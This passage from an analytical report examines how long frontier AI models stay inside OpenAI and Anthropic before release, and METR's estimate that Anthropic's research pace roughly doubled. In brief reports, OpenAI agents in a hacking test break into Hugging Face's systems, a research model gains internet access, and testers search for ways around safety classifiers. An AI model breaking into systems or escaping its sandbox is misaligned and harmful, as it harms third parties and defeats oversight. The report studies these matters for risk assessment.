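Companies can afford few increases of that size, so the gain comes with a particular training run. A new large model starts from random weights, overtakes the company's previous best at some point in its training, and keeps improving, so capability inside the company rises steeply over weeks rather than in a day.

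*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses about 7,000 models to estimate the best benchmark scores attainable with a given amount of pretraining compute. The estimated scores rise smoothly with the logarithm of compute and then level off. The researchers assumed that shape when fitting the curves, so the curves are not independent evidence against jumps.

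A new training method can produce a step without a larger pretraining run. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compared the first reasoning models with the earlier GPT-4o on tests including AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one answer per problem | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024, consensus of 64 answers | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
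| GPQA Diamond, advanced science | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| Codeforces programming contests, percentile | 11 | 62 | 89 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% |

The gains were far larger in mathematics and programming than in general knowledge, and ARC Prize found only modest scores on ARC-AGI's abstract puzzles. When OpenAI released o1-preview, it already had a version of o1 that scored 30 points higher on AIME, but it did not release the full o1 until three months later.

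OpenAI also plotted o1's AIME accuracy against compute on a logarithmic scale. Accuracy rose smoothly with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think about each problem. OpenAI released nothing from the lower part of those curves, so the public went straight from GPT-4o to o1-preview.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek ran a cleaner experiment, training an existing base model by reinforcement learning alone to make R1-Zero. The model's AIME 2024 score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the run at 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised chip), or 3.75% of the compute DeepSeek had used for pretraining. The gain was large and took relatively little compute, but *A Review of DeepSeek Models'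 Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes it as continuous throughout the run.

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours testing whether such gains are predictable. For a fixed model, dataset and method, they fitted the pass rate R with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed for half the total gain, and B controls how steep the curve is. In the longest run, of 100,000 GPU-hours, a curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second half.

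If B is 1, a model has 9% of the total gain at a tenth of C_mid and 91% at ten times C_mid. Most of the improvement therefore takes a hundredfold increase in computing, which is practical only while reinforcement learning is a small part of the computing budget. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 3.75% as much computing as its pretraining. A tenfold increase would raise that to 37.5%, and a hundredfold increase to nearly four times pretraining's computing. A company with a new method can improve its models quickly for a few releases before the computing required slows it down. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning computing more than tenfold from o1 to o3, its next major reasoning model.

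A change of method can also raise the ceiling. Calculating the model's last layer with higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A laboratory could discover such a fix in an afternoon, but a model's weights would improve only gradually, as the laboratory trained it with the fix.

Predictions of this kind work over a short range. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found them highly reliable in mathematics when extrapolated to up to about twice the compute, but more variable in coding and planning. It also found that most academic-scale runs end before the curve levels off, so a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits about as well as the curve.

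Using more computing power to answer questions can raise a model's scores without changing its weights. With one answer per problem, o1 solved 74% of the AIME problems. It solved 93% when OpenAI generated 1,000 answers per problem and used a separate scoring function to choose among them. OpenAI also trained a version of o1 further for the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. That model scored 213 points with 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, which was above the gold-medal threshold.

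The effects of training and answer-time computing are hard to separate, because training affects how much a model gains from extra computing. Using the consensus of 64 answers instead of a single answer added 4 points to GPT-4o's AIME score but 12 to o1-preview's. R1-Zero also wrote longer answers as it trained, so part of its improvement came from extra computing at answer time.

### What unfinished models can already do

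A large step at release does not necessarily come from the final weeks of training. *ZGCM-1* (2026) gives unusually detailed evidence from an open model with 7 billion weights. The model's developers tested 54 checkpoints on the same questions during general pretraining. Each score in the table averages five neighbouring checkpoints, and the last column compares the 2.5-trillion-token average with the total gain.

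| Benchmark | Start | About 1.0 trillion tokens | About 2.5 trillion | End, about 4.2 trillion | Share of gain by 2.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 26.4% | 48.3% | 56.9% | 59.5% | 92% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 11.5% | 38.6% | 57.1% | 59.1% | 96% |
| HumanEval, programming | 13.7% | 28.3% | 36.5% | 43.5% | 76% |
| GSM-Symbolic, harder mathematics | 1.2% | 25.6% | 49.2% | 64.0% | 76% |

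About 60% of the way through training, the model had made nearly all of its eventual gain in general knowledge and school mathematics, but only about three-quarters of its gain in programming and harder mathematics. The GSM-Symbolic figures are rough because that test had only 50 questions.

The model then went through mid-training, a further stage of pretraining with more worked reasoning, instructions and records of AI agents at work. Mid-training used 0.6 trillion tokens, about an eighth of the total. To compare checkpoints, the developers briefly fine-tuned each one on the same examples. During mid-training, the model's score rose from 35.8% to 74.1% on the MATH-500 test and from 43.3% to 73.8% on a stricter version of HumanEval.

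This comparison probably exaggerates the jump. The developers ran three passes through the fine-tuning examples for the final model and two for the earlier ones. The MMLU score also rose from 44.2% to 72.6%, but the model had already scored about 59.5% without fine-tuning at the end of general pretraining. Part of the apparent gain may therefore reflect how well the model responded to fine-tuning.

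*ArchSpace* (2026) reports another large late gain. Mid-training raised one model's average score from 27.9 to 46.3 and another's from 26.2 to 40.5, although the later tests also allowed much longer inputs.

In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested nine checkpoints of their own model on a more practical skill, fixing real software bugs from SWE-bench Verified. Base models do not reliably follow instructions, so in each attempt the checkpoint continued from the first few steps of another model's work.

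| Checkpoint | New in this stage | Bugs fixed in one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| End of stage 2 | Higher-quality data and smaller training adjustments | 10.2% |
| Two-thirds through stage 3 | Records of agents at work, and longer inputs | 23.0% |
| End of stage 3 | As above | 27.3% |
| End of stage 4 | Still longer inputs | 30.0% |
| End of stage 5 | Still longer inputs | 30.7% |

The largest gain came when the developers added agent records and longer inputs together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Three-quarters of stage 3's gain had appeared by two-thirds of the way through the stage, which looks more like a fast rise than a sudden jump. Scores on conventional benchmarks barely changed over the last third of the stage, while the bug-fixing score rose by 4.4 points. A company that tracked only conventional benchmarks could miss such a gain in its own model.

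Post-training can still add a lot. Qin and colleagues found that the base version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B fixed 34% of the bugs in one attempt, while the finished version fixed 49%. For Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, the figures were 38% and 74%. The base and finished models worked through different software, so these differences don't reflect post-training alone.

Much of the improvement came from submitting a fix more often. MiMo's base version submitted an empty fix in 35% of attempts, compared with fewer than 2% for the finished version. The base version of Qwen3.5-35B could already solve many of the bugs, but unreliably. Given eight attempts, it fixed 56% of them at least once, more than the finished version fixed in one attempt.

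Post-training mattered less in 2023, at least for exams. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* found that GPT-4's base model did as well on average on multiple-choice questions as the version trained on human ratings. Developers now rely more on late training to produce reasoning and agent skills, so an unfinished checkpoint probably has a smaller share of the final model's value than it did then.

Those late stages can use little data. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion of mid-training and 50 or 100 billion for longer inputs, so the last two stages made up about 3% of the total. If a four-month run processed tokens at a constant speed, 3% would take about four days, and ZGCM-1's one-eighth would take about two weeks. Real schedules would be longer, because long inputs slow training down and frontier companies add extensive reinforcement learning.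 Still, a company's best model could improve greatly within a few weeks, even when no launch is near. A thief who copied the model before those weeks would miss the gains but, with the right data and methods, might need comparatively little computing to add them.

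## How long finished models have stayed inside companies

Late training can change a model greatly in a few weeks. Until the developer releases the new model, it holds improved weights while the public has only an older model. Developers seldom publish the dates needed to measure this wait. The table below gives the available dates for eleven models. "C" marks a date the company stated, "R" a date the press or outside researchers reported, and "I" a date inferred from other evidence. A dash means no known date.

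| Model | End of pretraining | First internal use, or date by which it existed | Announcement | Limited access | General release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Aug 2022 (R) | — | 14 Mar 2023 (C) | — | 14 Mar 2023 (C) |
| GPT-4o | — | — | May 2024 (C) | Testers, several months before release (C) | May 2024 (C) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Between Jan and Apr 2024 (I) | — | June 2024 (C) | — | June 2024 (C) |
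| o1 | — | Precursor by Nov 2023 (R); strong version by 12 Sept 2024 (C) | 12 Sept 2024 (C) | — | Preview 12 Sept, full model 5 Dec 2024 (C) |
| OpenAI's Olympiad model | — | By July 2025 (C) | July 2025 (C) | — | Unknown |
| Claude Mythos Preview | — | 24 Feb 2026 (C) | 7 Apr 2026 (C) | Early customers by 26 Mar (R), partners 7 Apr (C) | None; successor on 9 June 2026 (C) |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | — | Before 9 June 2026 (C) | 9 June 2026 (C) | Mythos 5, 9 June (C) | Fable 5, 9 June 2026 (C) |
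| Anthropic's "Model 2" | — | By 14 Aug 2026 (C) | 14 Aug 2026 (C) | — | None planned (C) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | June 2026 or later (I) | Before 1 Sept 2026 (C) | 1 Sept 2026 (C) | Mythos 5.1, 1 Sept (C) | Fable 5.1, 1 Sept 2026 (C) |
| GPT-6 Astra | About July 2026 (I) | Before 3 Sept 2026 (C) | Aug 2026 (C) | 3 Sept 2026 (C) | Promised within days of 3 Sept (C) |
| Anthropic model behind the 3SUM proof | — | By 5 Oct 2026 (R) | 5 Oct 2026 (R) | — | Unknown |

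No model has a firm date for every milestone, and several of the dates need explaining before anyone subtracts one from another.

### From GPT-4 to the Olympiad model

OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, according to *How useful is the information you get*, an essay by Buck and Anders from the AI safety group Redwood Research. OpenAI spent those months turning the base model into an assistant and testing it. In August 2022 it therefore had only the base model, which already contained much of the finished GPT-4's knowledge.

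OpenAI disclosed that more than 100 outside testers had access to GPT-4o for several months before its release, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. They used snapshots from different stages of training, so the final version may have existed for only a small part of that time.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been trained 9 to 12 months earlier, or roughly between late January and late April 2024. Anthropic had released two models under that name, one in June 2024 and an updated one in October. The lag between training and release was two to five months if he meant the first and six to nine if he meant the second.

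The remark is also ambiguous because "training" could mean pretraining alone or everything up to the finished model. The two figures could be the start and end of a single run, which would then have finished in April, about two months before the June release. They could also be a deliberately vague range for one date. The shorter lag better indicates how long new weights stayed internal. If the October version was the same base model with more post-training, its longer lag mostly measures how long Anthropic kept improving a model that was already on sale.

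The longest claimed delay is for o1. Buck and Anders say that OpenAI kept it secret for ten months, from November 2023, when a research project known as Q* already existed, to the release of o1-preview in September 2024. Those ten months run from a research result to a product. A research result shows that a method works on some model, which may be small and good at only a narrow set of problems. OpenAI still had to apply the method to a large model, make that model useful for ordinary requests and test it, so anyone who copied the weights in November 2023 would have got a prototype.

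Training alone could have taken less than ten months. DeepSeek later added reasoning to an existing base model fairly cheaply, but it already knew from o1 that the approach worked, whereas OpenAI had to find that out.

A shorter lag for o1 is easier to defend. When OpenAI released o1-preview, it already had results from a much stronger version. ChatGPT users got the full model 84 days later, on 5 December, and developers on 17 December.

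OpenAI's experimental model reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, which gives a rough start date for measuring how long it stayed inside the company, but there is no known end date. OpenAI staff said at the time that the company did not plan to release anything with that level of mathematical skill for several months. GPT-5 came out a few weeks later as a separate model. Because the Olympiad model had no product name, outsiders cannot tell which later release, if any, was developed from it.

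### Claude Mythos Preview's route to the public

Anthropic gave an unusually precise date for Mythos Preview's first internal use, saying that staff received an early version on 24 February 2026. Early signs during training had suggested that the model would be very capable, so for the first time Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use a model widely. It wanted some assurance that the model would not damage its internal systems. The weights were already strong before 24 February, so counting from that date gives a minimum for how long the model stayed inside the company.

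The public learned of the model 30 days later through a data leak. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that customers with early access were already trying it. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, 42 days after its first internal use, and said its safety policy did not require it to withhold the model from general sale. Staff had started with an early snapshot, but the published test results are mostly for a final one, so training had continued in the meantime. Anthropic therefore had the finished Mythos Preview for less than 42 days before releasing it to the first announced users, and possibly for much less.

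Mythos Preview never went on general sale. Fable 5, launched on 9 June, was a new model, although Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes it as a public version arriving less than three months after the restricted one. The public waited 105 days, from 24 February to 9 June, for Mythos Preview's level of general capability. Fable 5's own lag was shorter. Anthropic's staff used its twin, Mythos 5, extensively before release, but they could hardly have been using the finished model since February.

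An end date of 9 June leaves out a later period when the models were unavailable. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, after a US government export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. The first period of public access therefore lasted three days. Anthropic later restored both models. Mythos 5 returned to a set of US organisations after the government approved it, according to the timeline in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

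The lag also varies by skill. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, so customers could use the new model for programming in June but not for hacking. Opus 5 in July and Fable 5.1 in September let all users search source code for vulnerabilities, so the public waited about five months for that skill. Anthropic reserved more dangerous skills, such as turning a vulnerability into a working attack, for vetted users.

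### Models from August to October 2026

Anthropic's August risk report described an internal model, "Model 2", that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Staff used both models heavily for programming, agent work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2 and told Axios that it routinely trains many exploratory versions that it does not intend to sell. The risk report also described a "Model 1", about as capable as the Mythos models, which Anthropic did not expect to deploy widely even among its own staff, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

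A company can keep a model internal forever but soon release another that is at least as capable. Eighteen days after the risk report, Anthropic released Fable 5.1, which beat Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on most of its tests.

Anthropic gives Fable 5.1 a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, meaning its training data ends that month, so the finished weights cannot have existed before June. Anthropic released the model on 1 September, which left at most three months for the rest of training, internal use and safety testing.

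The time between a model's knowledge cutoff and its release sets only an upper limit on how long the finished model stayed inside the company, because a company may stop collecting data long before it stops training. According to OpenAI's technical report, most of GPT-4's pretraining data ended in September 2021, although pretraining continued until August 2022. GPT-4 was released to the public 18 months after its cutoff, compared with two to three months for Fable 5.1. Developers may now add recent data late in training, so the shorter gap does not necessarily mean the whole process has become six times as fast.

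GPT-6 Astra's dates are less certain. The outside reference page *GPT 6* estimates that pretraining ended in about July 2026, which would put the launch on 3 September only five to nine weeks later. The page also dates a pause in Astra's reinforcement learning to 14–28 August, which conflicts with OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). According to OpenAI, the company paused some training for two weeks and continued with smaller runs, but kept larger runs for future versions of Astra on hold for longer, restarting one of them on 28 August. The page seems to have confused the two-week pause with the longer one, so its July estimate may be unreliable too.

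At launch, OpenAI gave Astra to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying users and software developers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of trusted testers had access to its strongest hacking capabilities.

In the most recent case, the computer scientists Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published an algorithm on 5 October 2026 for 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. The algorithm is slightly faster than many experts had thought possible. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which they then simplified and strengthened. As with the Olympiad model, the date shows only that the model existed by then. If it was an early version of Fable 5.2, which was public by mid-November, the wait after the paper was at most about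 six weeks. If it was a separate research model, it may never be released.

### What fills the delay

Post-training fills much of the time between the end of pretraining and release. Anthropic ran alignment tests on Fable 5.1 throughout its post-training. The same week can therefore count as training, testing and internal use, so adding up the time spent on each does not give the total.

Building safeguards can take longer than testing. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, it said it hoped to offer that level of capability to everyone once it had strong enough protections against misuse. It spent the next two months on classifiers, separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests and stop the main model from answering them. In a bug bounty, a scheme that pays for reported flaws, participants spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal way around the classifiers and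 didn't find one. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

Companies can shorten this stage by accepting cruder safeguards. Anthropic wanted to release Fable 5 as soon as it safely could, so it deliberately made the model's classifiers too broad, and they blocked some harmless requests. More precise classifiers would have delayed the release.

Safety reviews now also take place before internal use. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company introduced alignment tests that Astra models had to pass before staff could use them. It then restricted their use for a period before making them widely available as coding agents. OpenAI also encrypted Astra's checkpoints and tightened access to them.

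In November 2026 OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* made this a general rule. A model must now pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. During research, OpenAI keeps the model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. During staff use, it tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely, and for release it adds protection against large-scale misuse.

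The rule should make "first internal use" a clearer milestone at OpenAI, because a formal decision will precede it. The delay the rule adds depends on the reviews. Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview took one day, but a model that fails its review could need weeks of further training.

Some delays occur before a model is finished. During a hacking test, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by halting reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It halted training and evaluation of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, as OpenAI disclosed in November. Anthropic stopped using its riskier training environments on pre-release models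 for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

More such delays are likely. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

Pausing training and holding a finished model both postpone the launch, but only holding a finished model lengthens the time between its completion and its release. If OpenAI pauses training for two weeks, both its staff and the public get the stronger model two weeks later. If it instead finishes the model and then spends two weeks on safeguards, the stronger weights already exist inside the company during those two weeks.

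Serving capacity also affects the delay, though by how much is hard to measure. Mythos Preview cost more than twice as much to use as Fable 5, which suggests it needed more computing power per answer. Anthropic expected very high demand for Fable 5 and planned to include it in subscriptions only until 22 June, then charge for it separately until the company had enough computing power. A company that is short of chips has a reason to launch later or to fewer people, even when the model is ready.

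Governments became part of the release process in 2026. Anthropic deployed Mythos 5 in collaboration with the US government and planned to consult it on widening access. The June export-control directive showed that a government could also reverse a release. Partners can speed up limited access without speeding up general release. For example, Anthropic extended its security programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries while the public still had no access.

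Commercial timing is the hardest reason to document, because companies rarely admit to it. Fortune (2026) noted that Fable 5 came out just over a week after Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public. Fable 5.1 and Astra launched within about two days of each other. The timing in either case could be a coincidence. The better evidence is indirect. A company that launches too late may find that a rival has already taken the lead, which happened repeatedly in 2025 and 2026, according to the public record.

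### Why the documented cases are a biased sample

Every model in the table comes from OpenAI or Anthropic, and most are there because something unusual happened. Companies and the press have little reason to write about the wait when a finished model is released within a few weeks. Suppose a company releases nine models after one month each and a tenth after ten months. If only the tenth wait is reported, the documented average is ten months, while the true average is 1.9 months.

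Models that are never released create a bias in the other direction. They have no release lag, so an average over released models leaves out the longest waits. Statisticians call such cases censored, because only the minimum length of the wait is known. Anthropic's exploratory models would belong to this group, but many of them are probably weaker than the models it sells, so counting them all as hidden frontier models would also be a mistake.

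Outsiders usually learn about an unreleased model when its developer announces something it has achieved, when somebody leaks it, or when a safety policy calls for disclosure. Even then, the disclosure can leave out a model that staff have only just received. Anthropic published a risk report on 24 February, the day its staff got Mythos Preview, and the most capable model in that report was Opus 4.6.

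Legal reporting helps only partly. Buck and Anders note that California's SB 53 requires companies to report to the state every three months on risks from models they use internally. If a company releases a model six weeks after finishing it, the model may be public before the report covering its internal use is due.

Companies also have good reason to keep these dates secret, since rivals could learn from them how fast they must move. In October 2026, when METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, Anthropic said it made redactions to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Training schedules would be an obvious thing to redact for the same reason.

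### Are the delays growing or shrinking?

Buck and Anders argued in spring 2026 that companies were releasing models fairly soon after finishing training and evaluation, mainly because of competition. OpenAI's lead had shrunk so much since ChatGPT's launch that it probably could no longer hold back a leading model for seven months. They treated Mythos Preview as only a partial exception because Anthropic had published its test results soon after deploying it internally, so outsiders knew roughly what the model could do even though they could not use it.

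Earlier, The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. If those reports were right, part of the faster pace came from less testing.

By August, Dylan Patel, the founder of the research company SemiAnalysis, saw the opposite trend. He said that frontier releases were clearly slowing and that the gap between internal and public models was widening, according to Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic和OpenAI，模型越强越“不敢发布”*. He blamed politics, arguing that companies had added overly aggressive classifiers to reassure regulators while continuing to use their newest models internally to build the next ones.

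Patel's first example, that OpenAI still had not released its next model, was out of date about two weeks later, when OpenAI launched Astra. His second was an Anthropic model that had finished training in February but had not been formally released. Wallstreetcn calls it "Metis", probably a mishearing of Mythos, since the dates match. Fable 5 had already brought most of that model's capability to the public in June, but Patel's complaint about classifiers still applied to cybersecurity and biology.

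Part of the disagreement comes from confusing the time between launches with each model's lag between the end of training and release. Either can grow while the other stays the same. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) observed that OpenAI was releasing models more slowly than its rivals, but slower training could explain this as easily as a longer wait afterwards. OpenAI's pauses that summer were at least partly due to slower training.

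A fairer comparison groups lags by the milestone they start from.

| Counting from | Model | Time to general release |
|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | GPT-4 (2023) | About 7 months |
| End of pretraining | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 2–5 months, on the likelier reading |
| End of pretraining | Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | At most 3 months |
| End of pretraining | GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 1–2 months, if the outside estimate is right |
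| Published results of a stronger version | o1 (2024) | 3 months |
| First internal use | Mythos Preview, to the release of Fable 5 (2026) | 3.5 months |
| Research result | o1-preview (2024) | 10 months |

Only the first group has enough cases to show a trend, which is toward shorter delays. None of the later models took as long to release as GPT-4, even if Amodei's remark is read generously as meaning five months. The evidence is limited, because two of the four dates are inferred from indirect clues and one is an outsider's estimate. Fable 5.1 may also have built on an earlier model's training, which would make it a poor comparison for GPT-4.

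The Mythos case shows that fear of misuse can add months to a delay that competition would otherwise have shortened. For two months, Anthropic was willing to give the model to partners but not to the public, and it built safeguards during that time. OpenAI did the same with Astra for a shorter period. The Mythos case does not show that delays have grown over time, because no earlier model in the table has dates for both first internal use and general release.

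The delay therefore probably now depends on the type of capability. For general work, customers in 2026 typically seem to wait one to three months after the main training ends, compared with about seven months for GPT-4. For advanced hacking and some biology, staff and vetted partners may have the full capability for much longer before ordinary customers get it, if they ever do.

The stricter rules had not stopped launches by late 2026. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were both public by mid-November, within eleven weeks of the September models. Buck and Anders expect a bigger change if one company pulls clearly ahead, for example because its own AI is speeding up its research. That company would have less to fear from rivals and could keep its best model for internal use, so competition would no longer keep the delays short.

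## What insiders and outside assessors report about the gap

### From months to capability

A lag in months says little until someone converts it to capability. Just after a launch, the internal-public gap is

gap = r × L + S

where r is the pace of progress inside the company, L is the release lag, and S is any step the company has made but not yet released. The pace has to leave out that step, or the step counts twice.

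At the public frontier's recent pace of about 14 ECI points a year, a seven-month lag like GPT-4's amounts to 8.2 points. An unreleased step can add more to the gap than a short lag does. If a company has an unreleased 5-point step, a two-month lag leaves a gap of 7.3 points instead of 2.3. Without the step, a gap that large would require a lag of more than six months.

The time horizon grows exponentially, so a company L months ahead of the best public models would have a horizon 2^(L/D) times as long, where D is the doubling time in months. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, with the best public models reaching up to 27 hours. A company three months ahead would therefore have a horizon 2^(3/3.6) ≈ 1.8 times as long, or about 48 hours.

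The table shows what happens if the pace doubles and the lag stays the same.

| Lag | ECI gap at 14 points a year | ECI gap at 28 points a year | Horizon ratio, doubling every 3.6 months | Horizon ratio, doubling every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2.3 | 4.7 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 3 months | 3.5 | 7.0 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 7 months | 8.2 | 16.3 | 3.8 | 14.8 |

The ECI gap doubles and the horizon ratio squares. A company would have to halve its lag to keep the gap the same. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects the gap to widen for this reason and suspects the lags will grow too.

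Outsiders would notice a speed-up late. Suppose a company releases models often, each three months after finishing it, and doubles its pace of progress on 1 January. By 1 April its best internal model has gained 7 points, but the model it launches that day was finished on 1 January. The public chart still shows the old pace, while the gap between the company's best internal and public models has grown from 3.5 points to 7. Only someone with the company's internal scores and their dates could see this as it happened.

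### METR's eleven weeks with Anthropic's records

In spring 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their best internal models for a report on the risks of AI agents inside AI companies. METR later studied the pace of research at Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

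*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models. METR could reanalyse Anthropic's scores but did not produce its own.

The main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. For models that Anthropic never released, METR used the date when most employees could use them. It found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

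The scores of released Claude models could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos Preview, with much the same pace of progress before and after it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that this was a valid reading of the public scores but thinks the internal scores of unreleased models rule it out. Including those scores raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to about 1.9. METR was more cautious. Brinsa reports that it found the newer unreleased models made a lasting change of pace more plausible than a one-time jump.

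A level shift widens the gap only until the company releases a model with the improvement, whereas a slope change makes every later gap larger, even if the release lag stays the same.

METR's interval leaves out much of the uncertainty, because it covers only the error in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR said this may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If the earlier scores were too low, the true acceleration is smaller. Anthropic also had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, which would make its later progress look faster by comparison.

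Mixing internal and public dates could also bias estimates of the pace of progress, as it can for Mythos Preview. If released models kept their launch dates and the lag between internal use and launch was two months, a year of progress that ended with an internal model would seem to take about ten months, and the pace would look 20% too high.

Based on benchmarks and other evidence, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and said that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. Anthropic's old trend line rose by about 13.6 AECI points a year, so a two-month lag would mean a gap of 2.3 points. At twice that pace, the gap would be 4.5 points, and METR's range of speeds gives a gap of about 3 to 7 points. Even if the lag is taken as known, the size of the gap was still uncertain by more than a factor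 of two after eleven weeks of unusual access.

### What Anthropic kept back

Anthropic redacted material including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, so readers have to trust METR on much of this. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive.

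Bot Mutiny lists other weaknesses that METR disclosed. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also noted that it might lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. But Mowshowitz says that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which makes confirmation bias less likely.

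In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI's effect on its research was "not yet" a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. The public statement matched Anthropic's best guess, but outside readers couldn't tell from it how close that guess was to two.

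The line matters because it is the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra reads the evidence as showing that Anthropic has crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the unredacted report. Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

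### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace has doubled, then without AI it would be about 1.2 times the old pace. METR called the guess substantially uncertain, and its reasons are redacted. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it thought factors other than AI probably mattered a good deal in late 2025.

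Anthropic staff disagreed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

A twelvefold gain for staff can be consistent with a twofold gain for the company. Cotra notes that progress comes from more training compute as well as better algorithms. If training compute keeps growing as before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If researchers' labour and the computing power for experiments matter equally to that work, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or about 4 to 9 times. Researchers then use up the easy ideas sooner,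 so after several months the required speed-up in labour might be nearer 10 times. Cotra stresses that this is very uncertain, and the polls are too weak to confirm it.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts this kind of model but disputes METR's 80%. Faster researchers give a company a strong reason to buy more computing power for experiments, which is separate from the training compute that METR ruled out. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

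software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

If labour and R&D compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying METR's 80% by that share gives 44%, and Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half. Part of the disagreement is over whether to credit AI for the extra computing power, since on this account Anthropic bought it because AI had made its researchers faster.

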